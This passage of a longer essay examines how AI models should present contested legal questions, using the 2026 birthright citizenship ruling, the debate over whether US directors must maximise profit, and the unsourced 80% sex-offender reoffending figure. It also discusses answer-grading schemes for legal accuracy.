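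The older evidence on temporary visitors is more mixed. During the Civil War, Union officers in Louisiana decided that they could conscript the locally born sons of French parents only if the parents were domiciled there when the sons were born. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice and a leading legal writer, suggested in 1834 that an exception for visitors' children would be a "reasonable qualification" of the general rule. Wurman takes Story's suggestion as support for the exception, but Roberts took it as evidence that the rule had none, since Story would not otherwise have needed to propose one.

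### Executive Order 14160 and *Trump v. Barbara*

Trump signed Executive Order 14160 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It denied citizenship to a child if the father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident and the mother was in the country either unlawfully or lawfully but temporarily. Mothers in the country temporarily included those on student and work visas, some of whom live there for a decade or more. The order applied to children born more than 30 days after it was signed, but courts blocked it before it took effect.

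Parents sued on behalf of children who would have lost their citizenship, and a federal judge in New Hampshire ruled for them. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling, holding that the Clause gives citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who are there unlawfully or temporarily. Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. He observed that words such as "mother", "lawful" and "temporary" appear often in the order but not in the Clause. He also found it unlikely that Congress had made citizenship depend on the parents' domicile, which is often hard to establish, when it hardly mentioned domicile.

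Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but relied on a federal statute, first passed in 1940 and re-enacted in 1952, that uses the same words as the Clause. He reasoned that by then those words were generally understood to include the broad rule from *Wong Kim Ark*, so Congress had made that rule part of the statute, which a president cannot change by order.

Kavanaugh thought the Constitution itself allowed more exceptions to birthright citizenship. He reasoned that courts could recognise new exceptions just as they apply the constitutional limits on searches to cars, which did not exist when those limits were written. Large-scale illegal immigration was new, and he thought it resembled the old exceptions because the parents in each case belonged to other nations. He concluded that Congress could pass a law like Trump's order. Roberts objected that this principle would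 also have excluded Wong Kim Ark, although Kavanaugh accepted that Wong's case was correctly decided.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the Citizenship Clause covers only people born and domiciled in the United States. He thought *Wong Kim Ark* applied only to children whose parents had their permanent home there. Justice Samuel Alito would have required the child to owe allegiance only to the United States at birth.

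Gorsuch also wrote separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), he questioned whether the order could lawfully apply to parents who live permanently in the country in violation of immigration law. His approach could protect some children whom Lash would exclude, but it could also leave out tourists' children, whom Lash would cover.

### Why reports give both 6–3 and 5–4

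The two scores answer different questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order unlawful? | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett, Jackson, Kavanaugh | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch |
| Does the order violate the Constitution? | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett, Jackson | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch |

Coyle (2026), in *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement*, clearly explains the difference between the 6–3 vote on the ruling and the one-vote margin on the constitutional question. Other accounts give only one of these counts. The University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Ilan Wurman's Scholarship Cited in Supreme Court Birthright Citizenship Dissent* (2026) describes a 6–3 ruling that preserved the established interpretation of the Citizenship Clause, while *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship* describes a constitutional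 principle that "survived by one vote". Congressional Digest's *Trump v. Barbara* mistakenly calls Roberts's opinion a "6-3 majority opinion", since only five justices joined it.

A model that has seen both numbers can say that the Court struck down the order 6–3 and divided 5–4 on whether it violated the Constitution. It should not choose the more common number or present the two as conflicting reports. The 5–4 vote matters because Congress could have changed the rule by passing an ordinary law if the ruling had been based only on the statute. Five votes make the constitutional ruling a holding, so overriding it requires a constitutional amendment or a later decision of the Court.

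### Three ways to measure support

Before the ruling, a model deciding how much space to give the narrow readings could have considered how many scholars held them, how strong their arguments were, or how likely the readings were to win in court. These measures pointed to different answers.

The narrow readings deserved a brief mention, judging by the number of scholars who defend them. Ramsey, who describes the broad reading as the one most scholars accept, names only thirteen authors who have defended a narrow one since 1985. But the count is a rough guide. Constitutional scholars signed a joint statement in 2018 opposing an earlier plan for such an order, published by the Center for American Progress, but their signatures did not represent separate investigations. On the other side, Wurman told Fox News that a recent wave of support was meant to reinforce the point that the question was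 not settled, so some of the new articles were intended to make the issue look more contested.

The strength of the arguments justified more space, though scholars disagreed about how much. The political scientist Keith Whittington saw no "serious originalist case" for the order, in a post quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors. The federal judge in New Hampshire who ruled against the order called the government's arguments "nonfrivolous", a low standard that an argument can meet and still lose every time. In *Jurisdiction and Citizenship*, Wurman (2026) himself claims only that the case for and against the order is "more complicated than either side has assumed". The historical evidence justified a few sentences on the narrow readings, with more doubt about the children of temporary visitors than about the children of parents in the country unlawfully.

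The order looked unlikely to survive in court. Frost told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that every court to consider it had found it likely to be unlawful. After the Supreme Court heard the case in April, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance that the order would take effect before August at 7%. It did not, but four of the nine justices rejected the majority's view of the Constitution. The order's chances could be low even with the justices so divided on the Constitution, because it could fail on the statute alone, as it did for Kavanaugh.

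How a model should present the dispute depends on what the person wants to know. In May 2026, a pregnant student on a visa needed to know that courts had blocked the order, that her child would probably be a citizen and that a Supreme Court decision was due within weeks. A history student asking what the Clause originally meant needed the arguments, with the number of scholars on each side as context. Giving either of them two equally long, equally confident accounts would have been false balance. But leaving out the narrow readings would have made the dissents hard to understand when they appeared.

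### The law and whether the Court was right

Since 30 June 2026, the answer to "Is a child born in the United States to parents on tourist visas a citizen?" has been yes. The narrow exceptions for diplomats and a few others still apply, but the answer need not mention Wurman, Lash or the dissents. If someone asks instead whether the Court decided the case correctly, the answer should include the disagreement. The broad reading has better support in the text and history of the Clause, but the 5–4 vote and the scholars' arguments show that the other view has serious defenders.

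A model can mistakenly treat a dissent as a reason to hedge about the law. This mistake is easy to make with the birthright citizenship decision because far more of its text presents Thomas's argument than the holding. The majority opinion is 26 pages long, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*, gives the length of Thomas's dissent as 91 pages.

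Summaries can also introduce mistakes. Coyle reports that Alito joined Thomas's dissent, but the decision lists only Gorsuch as joining it. The Congressional Research Service describes Thomas as limiting the Clause to Black people already in the country and their descendants, but he wrote that it protected people born and domiciled there "regardless of their race". A model should rely on the decision itself for the votes and the holding.

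The narrow vote matters to someone who asks how secure the rule is because, as Coyle points out, one changed vote could put it at risk. That is a prediction about a future Court, and it does not make the present law less certain.

### What developers and the US government ask of models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, say that models should explain how much support each significant view has and give it attention in proportion. For *Barbara*, this means a model should not give the broad and narrow readings equal space when someone asks what the law is. But "support" can mean any of the three measures above, and a model that estimates it from training text may count repetitions, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent.

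Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for balanced information on "genuinely contested" questions but says this does not permit "false balance". Claude's reticence is meant mostly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should therefore state the holding of *Barbara* plainly, but should normally not give its own opinion if someone asks whether the country ought to have birthright citizenship.

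The question of whether the case was rightly decided is harder to classify, because the answer depends partly on historical evidence and partly on how judges should interpret old texts. In 2025 people also disagreed about whether the question was genuinely contested. Whittington thought there was no serious originalist argument for the order, and Wurman thought there was. A rule that first requires deciding whether a question is contested gives little help when people disagree about that.

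Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation, published in November 2025, is narrower. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach political topics from opposing sides, and an AI grader compares the two answers. A pair on this topic might consist of requests for one essay defending birthright citizenship and another attacking it. A model that wrote a careful essay for one side and three cursory paragraphs for the other would score badly.

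That is a useful check for political bias, but it does not measure whether a model's answers about the law are accurate. A model could write two excellent essays and still tell a mother that her child's citizenship is uncertain. A test of accuracy would include questions about what the law is, some dated before 30 June 2026 and others after it. It would check whether the answers changed on the right date and whether they separated the holding from arguments about its merits.

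An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to write them into contracts. Truth-seeking includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. After *Barbara*, a model that follows this principle should report the holding and, if asked about the history, describe the evidence on both sides.

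Before the ruling, the Department of Justice (2026) told the Supreme Court that Trump's order "restores the original meaning" of the Clause, although every court to rule on the order had ruled against it. Under the same principle, an agency could have regarded a supplier's model as biased against the government's position for following the courts. The objection to the rule is that the customer judging whether an answer is truthful may also be a party to the dispute. A contract could reduce that risk by requiring models to follow the highest court that has ruled and to identify the government's position as a litigant's argument until a court accepts it.

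## Whether US company directors must maximise profit

Journalists and economists often write that US law requires directors, whom shareholders elect to oversee a company, to maximise profit. The law professor Lynn Stout complained in *How Shareholder Primacy Gets Corporate Law Wrong*, a chapter of her book *The Shareholder Value Myth*, that they present this as "undisputed fact". In *The myth of governing for shareholder value*, she recalls that her professors taught her the rule in the early 1980s, and that she stopped believing it as she read more cases. In *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, Miller (2023) calls denials of the rule "shocking" because he thinks Delaware's highest court settled the question long ago.

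No single ruling has ended this dispute, as rulings did for the EU right to explanation and birthright citizenship. But much of it arises because the popular statement combines three claims:

1. Directors must ultimately serve the shareholders, rather than employees, customers or the public.
2. Directors must maximise the shareholders' profit.
3. Courts will hold directors liable if they fail to do so.

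Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the third. The answers also depend on where a company is incorporated, because company law in the United States is mostly state law. A company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs its directors' duties. Lipton (2025), in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, notes that Delaware, with 0.3% of the US population, has been the preferred state for incorporation for over a century.

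### *Dodge v. Ford*

The most famous authority is a Michigan case about the Ford Motor Company. By 1916 the company had a surplus of about $112 million, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, had stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to cut car prices, build a huge new factory and spread the benefits of industry to more workers. John and Horace Dodge sued. They owned 10% of the shares between them and had used their Ford dividends to start a rival car company.

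In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld an order for Ford Motor Company to pay more than $19 million in dividends. It wrote that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. The ruling supports the first claim but gives much weaker support to the other two, because the same judges let Henry Ford build his factory and left wages and prices to the directors, observing that "judges are not business experts".

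Scholars disagree about whether the famous passage is part of the holding. Bainbridge (2023), in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, argues that it is, because the judges had to find that Ford had abused his discretion before they could order a dividend, and they based that finding on his running the company mainly for the benefit of people other than its shareholders. Lipshaw, in *The False Dichotomy of Corporate Governance Platitudes*, reads the holding more narrowly, as forbidding only a general plan to benefit mankind that is unconnected to shareholders' profit.

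Three of the eight judges agreed with the result but not with everything the majority wrote about dividends. They did not explain why. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, infers that they objected to the passage about the purpose of a company, because the rest of the discussion was routine.

Rhee also counted citations of the case between 1919 and 2019. Courts cited it 70 times, but only eight times for its statement about corporate purpose. Law reviews cited it 1,145 times, all but 37 of them after 1979. The case is therefore famous because of professors, and a model that measured its authority by how often it appears would greatly overestimate its influence on judges.

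But the counts do not show that the claim is false. Rhee himself thinks judges adopted a shareholder-first rule from the 1980s onwards without relying on *Dodge*. The rebuttal has also become popular. Bainbridge found 98 law review articles from three years that cited Stout's book, so a model could also learn from repetition that the claim is a myth.

### What Delaware judges have decided

In *Unocal* (1985), a hostile takeover case, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that directors could consider a bid's effects on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. Stout cited this as evidence that directors can look beyond shareholders. A year later, in *Revlon*, the court added the condition that there must be "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Bainbridge points out that Stout's book quotes the *Unocal* passage without the *Revlon* condition.

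*Revlon* is also the best authority for the second claim. Once a board decides to sell the company, it must get the best price for the shareholders, and it may not favour a lower bid because the lower bidder would treat others better. Stout and Lipshaw regard this as an exception, and Stout inferred from it that directors need not maximise profit at other times. But a rule for companies that are for sale doesn't imply the opposite rule for other companies, and the condition about benefits to stockholders also applies to those companies.

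The closest modern parallel to *Dodge* is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned 28.4% of the classified advertising site craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company and ran it as a service to communities. They adopted a "poison pill", a defence against unwanted buyers of shares. William Chandler, then head of Delaware's specialist business court, struck it down, writing that directors could not use it to protect a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

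Lipshaw considers Chandler's wider remarks dicta, because the poison pill failed the ordinary test for takeover defences. But it failed that test because its purpose was not to protect value for shareholders. So at least a narrow version of the first claim, that directors cannot disregard the shareholders altogether, was necessary to the result. The judgment did not require craigslist to change how it did business, so it only weakly supports the idea that courts will make companies pursue profit.

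Delaware judges usually describe this as a duty to try. In *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must "attempt, within the law, to maximize the long-run interests" of shareholders. A board that raises wages because it expects to keep better staff satisfies this duty, even if profits fall next year or the plan fails. The claim that directors must maximise profit is therefore wrong if it means that they must achieve the highest possible profit, but roughly right in Delaware if it means that they must honestly try.

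### Why courts rarely enforce the duty

Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was best for the company. A shareholder normally loses unless they can rebut that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder complained that the owners of Chicago's baseball stadium refused to install lights for night games, allegedly out of concern for the neighbourhood. The Illinois judges dismissed the case and said deciding whether the choice was correct was beyond their "jurisdiction and ability".

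Rhee reports that no court has ever held directors liable merely because an informed, disinterested, good-faith decision about running the business failed to maximise profit. The third claim is therefore mostly false. Macey (2020) concludes in *The Central Role of Myth in Corporate Law* that the duty is a myth, though he thinks investor pressure leads directors to maximise shareholder value anyway.

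Bainbridge replies that the business judgment rule only stops judges from deciding whether directors broke the duty, so the duty still exists. Similarly, a speed limit still applies on a road that the police never patrol. Lipshaw thinks this treats the exception as the norm, because the business judgment rule decides nearly all the cases. In Lipshaw's view, that rule is therefore the law, and the grand statements about shareholders are platitudes.

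About thirty states, but not Delaware, also have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities. Legislatures passed most of them to help boards resist the takeovers of the 1980s and early 1990s. The statutes weaken the first claim in those states, but they do not require directors to consider these groups or expressly allow directors to harm shareholders for others' benefit. Courts have cited them in just over thirty decisions, so there is little case law on how far they go.

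Companies that want a different duty can become benefit corporations, a version of which Delaware has offered since 2013. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter, so the first claim is false for these companies. The form's existence is modest evidence that the claim is true of ordinary companies, because it suggests legislators saw a need for an alternative, but they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

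### How much disagreement is left

The table separates the scholars' views on the three claims, as they apply to ordinary companies.

| Scholar | Must directors put shareholders first? | Must they try to maximise shareholder value? | Do courts enforce this in everyday decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stout | No | Only when selling the company | No |
| Macey | Judges say so, but it is a myth | No | No |
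| Lipshaw | There is no general rule, but they cannot ignore shareholders | Only when selling the company | Hardly ever |
| Rhee | Yes, since the 1980s | Yes | No |
| Bainbridge and Leo Strine, a former Delaware chief justice | Yes | Yes, in the long run | Rarely |

They nearly agree on enforcement, which is what many people mean when they ask whether companies "have to" maximise profit. Macey's writing shows how much the wording matters. In 2008 he argued that the shareholder principle in *Dodge* was essential to the holding, and in 2020 he called the duty to maximise a myth. Both claims can be true, because a court can decide a case on a principle that later courts almost never enforce.

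One remaining disagreement is the philosophical question of whether a standard that judges state but seldom apply counts as law. Another has practical consequences. Bainbridge imagines a board deciding whether to close an obsolete factory, which would devastate one town but benefit the shareholders and the workers at a new plant. He thinks the board must close it, but if Stout was right, the board may keep it open. Lipshaw answers that real boards rarely face such a clear conflict, and that a board that wanted to save the factory could usually give a plausible long-term business reason. The dispute therefore matters most to directors who believe their decision will hurt shareholders and are unwilling to claim otherwise.

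Strine and Bainbridge have the better case on that question, at least for Delaware. Strine would like companies to have legal obligations to other groups, but says that Delaware law does not allow directors to put those groups first. Strine's view is valuable under Goldman's test for testimony, because he would have had little reason to hold it if the law were otherwise. But his articles are commentary, and Bainbridge goes too far in suggesting that they might count as law.

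Lipton's more recent account supports this view, saying that Delaware judges have stressed the priority of shareholders "aggressively" in recent years and have called other groups mere instruments for creating shareholder wealth. She traces the doctrine's rise to the business scandals of the 1960s and 1970s, which damaged public faith in managers. Shareholder returns offered a clear measure of managers' performance, while contracts and regulation were supposed to protect everyone else. Lipton accepts that this is Delaware's approach, though she doubts that it has kept politics out of business.

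### Naming the kind of dispute

Lawyers have standard phrases for legal disagreement, with different meanings. "Majority view" is another name for a majority rule, such as the one on careless accident victims. A "circuit split" is a disagreement between federal appeals courts about federal law, as in the scooter example. German lawyers write "herrschende Meinung" (prevailing opinion), or "h.M.", for the view that dominates among courts and scholars. Judges give this view weight but can depart from it.

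None of these phrases describes the dispute about directors well. There is no circuit split, because the duty comes from state law. The main disagreement is over how much of what Delaware judges have written is binding, so writing "courts are divided" would mislead people. A model should instead name the point in dispute and say who disagrees.

### A sample answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Are companies legally required to maximise profits?", and gives no other details. A good answer for a US reader would be:

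US company directors are not strictly required to maximise profit. Their duties depend on the state where the company has its legal home, which for many large companies is Delaware. Delaware courts say that directors must ultimately work for the shareholders' benefit, but they can raise wages or give to charity if they think shareholders will gain in the long run. Judges rarely second-guess honest, informed decisions, and no US court is known to have held directors liable just for failing to maximise profit. The duty is stricter when directors sell the company, because they must seek the best price, and directors who openly reject shareholders' interests can also lose in court. Scholars disagree about whether the general duty is binding. Leo Strine, a former Delaware chief justice, says it is, while the law professor Jeffrey Lipshaw says the judges' general statements about it are not. About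 thirty states let directors consider employees and communities, and benefit corporations must weigh such interests. A company that says the law forced it to choose the most profitable option is probably exaggerating. Directors who want to put another goal first would do well to take legal advice before acting.

Each sentence has a specific purpose.

| Sentence | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
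| Not in the strict sense | Corrects the popular claim without denying that directors have duties to shareholders |
| The state where the company has its legal home | The person named no state, and Delaware is the most useful one to assume for a large company |
| What Delaware courts say | *Revlon* and *eBay* support it, and "say" leaves room for the dispute about dicta |
| Judges rarely second-guess decisions | The business judgment rule is settled; "is known" signals that the second half rests on a scholar's research |
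| Selling the company or rejecting shareholders' interests | These are the situations in which relying on the general reassurance could be costly |
| Scholars disagree | Names a person on each side and limits the dispute to the point on which they differ |
| Thirty states and benefit corporations | Distinguishes what directors may do from what they must do |
| If a company says the law forced it | Tells an employee or customer how to treat a common excuse |
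| If you are a director | Warns the person who could bear the legal risk |

An overconfident assistant might write:

> Yes. Under *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), directors of US companies have a legal duty to maximise profits for shareholders, and courts will hold them liable if they fall short.

An assistant that only hedges might write:

> Some experts believe US company directors must maximise profits, while others believe they can consider all stakeholders. Laws vary, so it is worth consulting a lawyer.

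The first treats a Michigan decision as national law and adds a threat that courts almost never carry out. The second contains no false statement but gives the reader nothing to use. It also creates false balance by presenting two equal camps without mentioning that they largely agree about enforcement.

### Judging legal answers by their "warrant"

A program that only checked whether citations were real would pass the overconfident answer, because *Dodge* exists and is on topic. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter test of whether each important claim has a "legal warrant", meaning an authority that exists, supports the claim, applies in the right place and on the right date, and has the status the answer gives it.

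A grader first picks out the consequential claims, those that could change what a person does or how they judge a legal risk. The grader then links each claim to an authority and chooses one of seven labels:

- **Direct support:** the source states the claim and its conditions are met.
- **Inferential support:** the claim follows from the source by a legal inference.
- **Partial support:** the source supports only a narrower claim.
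- **Contradiction:** the source refutes the claim.
- **No address:** the source covers the topic but not the claim.
- **Out of scope:** the source does not apply, for example because it comes from another state.
- **Unsettled:** valid sources conflict, or no controlling source decides the point.

The grader separately records which of six things the answer does (answer, narrow, ask, warn, abstain or correct a false premise) and compares them with what the situation called for.

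Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrate this with six prompts. In one, a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A 30-day rule exists, but this person has 60 days because the opponent is a federal agency. A second prompt changes the opponent to a private company, which makes 30 days correct. In the other four, the user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision (she did not dissent), whether an overruled abortion test still applies, whether a bankruptcy deadline is absolute, and how long a tenant in an unnamed place has to file a claim about broken heating.

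For each prompt, they wrote three answers by hand: one that applied a default rule, one that refused, and one that stated only what the law supported. They then labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities from these 18 answers. The exercise shows that people can apply the labels and that an answer can cite a real, relevant source and still fail. They acknowledge that they tested no real models, so the results don't show how often models fail. They also say their case would be weaker if the labels rarely changed the verdicts of existing tests.

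### Scoring the three answers

Suppose a grader decides that the question about companies calls for answering, narrowing and warning. Taranukhin and Shwartz compare the acts using the F1 score, which for a single answer is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{acts that match}}{\text{acts performed} + \text{acts called for}}$$

| Answer | Support for its claims | Acts performed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Mostly direct | Answer, narrow, warn | 1.0 |
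| Overconfident | Partial for the duty, contradiction for liability | Answer | 0.5 |
| Hedging | No consequential claims | Abstain, warn | 0.4 |

The labels show clearly what is wrong with the overconfident answer. *Dodge* only partially supports a nationwide duty, and it contradicts the claim about liability because it leaves most business decisions to directors. But the overconfident answer gets a higher F1 score than the hedging one, even though the hedging answer is better for a director who might rely on it.

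Taranukhin and Shwartz use a veto that sets an answer's score to zero if it presents an unsafe, unsupported claim as settled. Their examples of high-risk claims include deadlines, custody and immigration, but not directors' duties. Test designers would have to decide in advance whether a wrong answer about those duties is dangerous enough to trigger the veto.

They also propose an error rate in which each claim $c$ has a weight $w(c)$ for the harm it could do:

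$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{total weight of unsupported, overbroad or out-of-scope claims}}{\text{total weight of all consequential claims}}$$

The overconfident answer has an error rate of 1, the worst possible, whatever the weights. The sample answer contains about a dozen consequential claims, so if the grader rejected one and weighted them all equally, its error rate would be about 0.08. The hedging answer contains none, so the formula divides zero by zero. Counting that as no error would reward assistants for avoiding the question, so a test must report the error rate together with the score for acts.

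The hardest claim to label in the sample answer is that no court is known to have held directors liable. No statute or judgment can establish that no court has done so, so the claim rests on Rhee's research, which is commentary. A strict grader might reject it even though it is probably the most useful fact in the answer.

The general duty is also difficult because graders may disagree about it. A grader who agrees with Bainbridge would find direct support for it in Delaware's cases, while one who agrees with Lipshaw would call it unsettled. Taranukhin and Shwartz want tests to preserve such disagreement, which is better than forcing a consensus. But graders can record it accurately only if they first separate whether directors owe a duty to shareholders from whether they must maximise profit and from how likely they are to lose in court. Otherwise, two graders who agree about the law could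 label "companies must maximise profits" differently.

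## The "frightening and high" reoffending rate in US court opinions

In opinions from 2002 and 2003, the US Supreme Court described the risk that convicted sex offenders will reoffend as "frightening and high". The 2002 opinion gave a figure of up to 80% for untreated offenders. Lower courts have often relied on the phrase when upholding rules on where offenders can live and how long the state supervises them. The 80% figure comes from one unsourced sentence in a popular magazine.

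Robert Lile, a Kansas prisoner, refused to list his past sexual activities for a treatment programme because the list could have exposed him to new charges. His punishment included a move to a higher-security unit and the loss of privileges. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 in *McKune v. Lile* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy argued that states have a vital interest in rehabilitating sex offenders because, after release, they are much more likely than other offenders to be rearrested for rape or sexual assault. He then cited the figure for untreated offenders to argue that treatment works. Only three justices joined his opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor provided the fifth vote but agreed only with the result.

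The phrase first appeared in an opinion without a majority. A year later, Kennedy quoted it in his majority opinion in *Smith v. Doe*. That ruling let Alaska put sex offenders on a public register even if they were convicted before the law was passed.

### From a magazine to the Supreme Court

*Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the figure through its citations to their sources. Kennedy cited only a manual for prison staff and therapists, the National Institute of Corrections' *A Practitioner's Guide to Treating the Incarcerated Male Sex Offender* (1988). He probably found the reference in a brief from the Solicitor General, the federal government's lawyer in the Supreme Court. The manual's figure came from Robert Freeman-Longo, who ran a treatment programme at Oregon State Hospital and had published it in *Psychology Today* in 1986 with his colleague Ronald Wall. In a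 copy of their article in the Alaska Legislature's files on a bill, the sentence containing the figure cites no study and specifies no time period or type of offence.

| Document | Wording | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychology Today*, 1986 | "as many as 80 percent" commit "more offenses" | None |
| Manual, 1988 | "around 80%" | Freeman-Longo, by name |
| *McKune*, 2002 | "estimated to be as high as 80%"; "frightening and high" | The manual |
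| *Smith*, 2003 | "frightening and high" | *McKune* |
| Iowa Supreme Court, 2005 | "frightening and high", according to "numerous authorities" | *Smith* alone |

The claim lost its qualifications as courts repeated it. The manual's preface named Freeman-Longo as the source of the estimate and warned that it might be exaggerated. Kennedy reprinted the warning but left out the name, so readers could no longer tell that the estimate was one therapist's. The opinion in *Smith* omitted the warning.

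The manual itself contained better evidence. A table on page 65 lists four studies of untreated sex offenders, in which between 10% and 37% committed new sex crimes. The largest study, which followed 2,934 Danish offenders for 12 to 24 years, found the 10% rate. Krauth and Smith put the rate for untreated offenders at about 60% in *Questions and Answers on Issues Related to the Incarcerated Male Sex Offender*, a booklet adapted from the manual for the same institute, but they admitted that reliable data were scarce.

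Freeman-Longo, who now goes by Longo, told Yoder in *What's the Real Rate of Sex-Crime Recidivism?* that he had estimated the number from certain groups of offenders who did not finish treatment. His article was meant to show that treatment works, and a high figure for untreated offenders supported that claim. Ellman and Ellman stress that he had a financial interest in treatment programmes and no research expertise. The missing data are a more serious problem, because someone with a financial interest can still report a correct number.

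Ellman and Ellman traced a second claim in the same way. In *Smith*, the Solicitor General told the justices that sex offenders are "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend", and credited the Justice Department's statistics bureau. The words came from a 1998 conference speech by Florence Shapiro, a Texas state senator, who had introduced them with "I like to say". The bureau had published the speeches with a notice, similar to the one in the manual, that they did not necessarily reflect its views. But the preamble to a California ballot measure attributed Shapiro's words to a Justice Department report, and the California Supreme Court later did the same.

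### What the follow-up studies found

A reoffending rate means little without knowing which new offences count, over how many years, and whether it measures arrests or convictions. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) has used arrest records to follow two large groups of released prisoners. *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from Prison in 1994* (Langan, Schmitt and Durose, 2003) covers men from 15 states, and *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from State Prison* (Alper and Durose, 2019) covers men and women from 30.

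| Share arrested after release | Released 1994, within 3 years | Released 2005, within 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offenders, for a new sex crime | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Other prisoners, for a sex crime | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Sex offenders, for any crime | 43% | 67% |
| Other prisoners, for any crime | 68% | 84% |

In the 2005 group, "sex crime" means rape or sexual assault. The rates for new sex crimes are far below 80%. The rates for all crimes are closer, and Freeman-Longo and Wall's "more offenses" could have meant any crime. But sex offenders are less likely than other prisoners to commit a new crime of any kind, so on that reading the figure is no reason to single them out.

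Kennedy's comparison with other offenders is better supported. In the 2005 group, the arrest rate for rape or sexual assault was more than three times as high among sex offenders as among other released prisoners. The Prison Policy Initiative's *BJS fuels myths about sex offense recidivism, contradicting its own new data* criticizes BJS's presentation of these results, because sex offenders had lower rearrest rates for all crimes combined than almost any other group. Both comparisons are accurate, but they count different crimes. However, a Canadian study that Ellman and Ellman cite found new sex offences among 3.7% of sex offenders and 3.2% of other offenders over about four and a half years, a difference that could be due to chance.

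The BJS figures combine treated and untreated offenders, so they cannot be used to test Kennedy's claim directly, but they do limit when it could be true. Overall, 7.7% of the 2005 group were arrested for a new sex crime. If 80% of the untreated offenders were arrested, then fewer than one in ten of the group could have been untreated, even if no treated offender was arrested.

Reoffending rates also vary widely between offenders, which an average doesn't show. Ellman and Ellman rely on a 2014 analysis by the psychologist Karl Hanson and colleagues, which pooled 21 studies of 7,740 sex offenders. Some of the studies counted new charges and others only convictions. Among offenders whom a standard risk test rated as high-risk, nearly 20% had a new recorded sex offence within five years and 32% within 15. Among low-risk offenders, the figures were about 2.5% and 5%. None of the high-risk offenders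 who went 16 years without a new sex offence had one recorded after that.

Some of this research was available before *McKune*. The American Psychological Association's *Staying in Treatment is Big Factor in Likelihood of Repeating Offense* (1998) reported on a review of 61 studies, in which 13.4% of offenders were known to have committed another sex offence within four to five years.

People who rebut the 80% figure can also choose a convenient measure. Reason's *'I'm Appalled,' Says Source of Phony Number* quotes a commentary that puts most results at around 3.5%, but that is a three-year rate. *Adult Sex Offender Recidivism*, Przybylski's review for the Justice Department, gives a range from 5% after three years to 24% after 15.

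### Crimes that never reach the police

All of these studies miss crimes that nobody reported or that led to no arrest. Przybylski concludes that the observed rates understate actual reoffending, and Alper and Durose acknowledge that their figures leave such crimes out. Yoder reports a hypothetical calculation by the Leadership Council on Child Abuse & Interpersonal Violence, a group of researchers and other experts. If every released offender committed another sex crime, victims reported 12% of the crimes, and half of those reports led to a conviction, the recorded rate would be only 6%.

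That calculation assumes one new crime per person. Someone who commits several has several chances of being caught. If each crime has an independent 6% chance of leading to a conviction, the chance of at least one conviction after $n$ crimes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.06)^n$$

which is 46% after ten crimes and 71% after twenty. If 80% of offenders each committed ten new crimes, about 37% of the whole group would have a new conviction. The low recorded rates could therefore conceal a true rate of 80% only if most of those who reoffended did so once or twice, or if their crimes were unusually hard to detect. Abuse within a family can be like that, because a child who stays silent about one assault may stay silent about all of them.

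The researchers Yoder interviewed doubt that the hidden share is so large. Elizabeth Letourneau of Johns Hopkins University thinks long studies catch most people who offend with any frequency, and Jill Levenson of Barry University points out that the authorities watch released offenders closely. Yoder also describes a Vermont study of two matched groups of 104 offenders. One group had to take lie-detector tests, which made its members more likely to admit unreported crimes. After five years, the recorded rate was 5.8% in that group and 6.7% in the other. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the tests may have deterred some crimes.

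Underreporting is a good reason not to present 7.7% as the share of people who reoffend, because the true share is higher by an unknown amount. But this uncertainty is not evidence for 80%, which Freeman-Longo and Wall did not derive from any estimate of hidden crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Commitment of Sexually Dangerous Persons* can mislead readers on this point. It refers to studies showing that almost all sex offenders eventually commit a new sex crime, but even in Hanson's high-risk group, about two thirds had no new sex crime on record after 15 years.

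### How other courts have used the phrase

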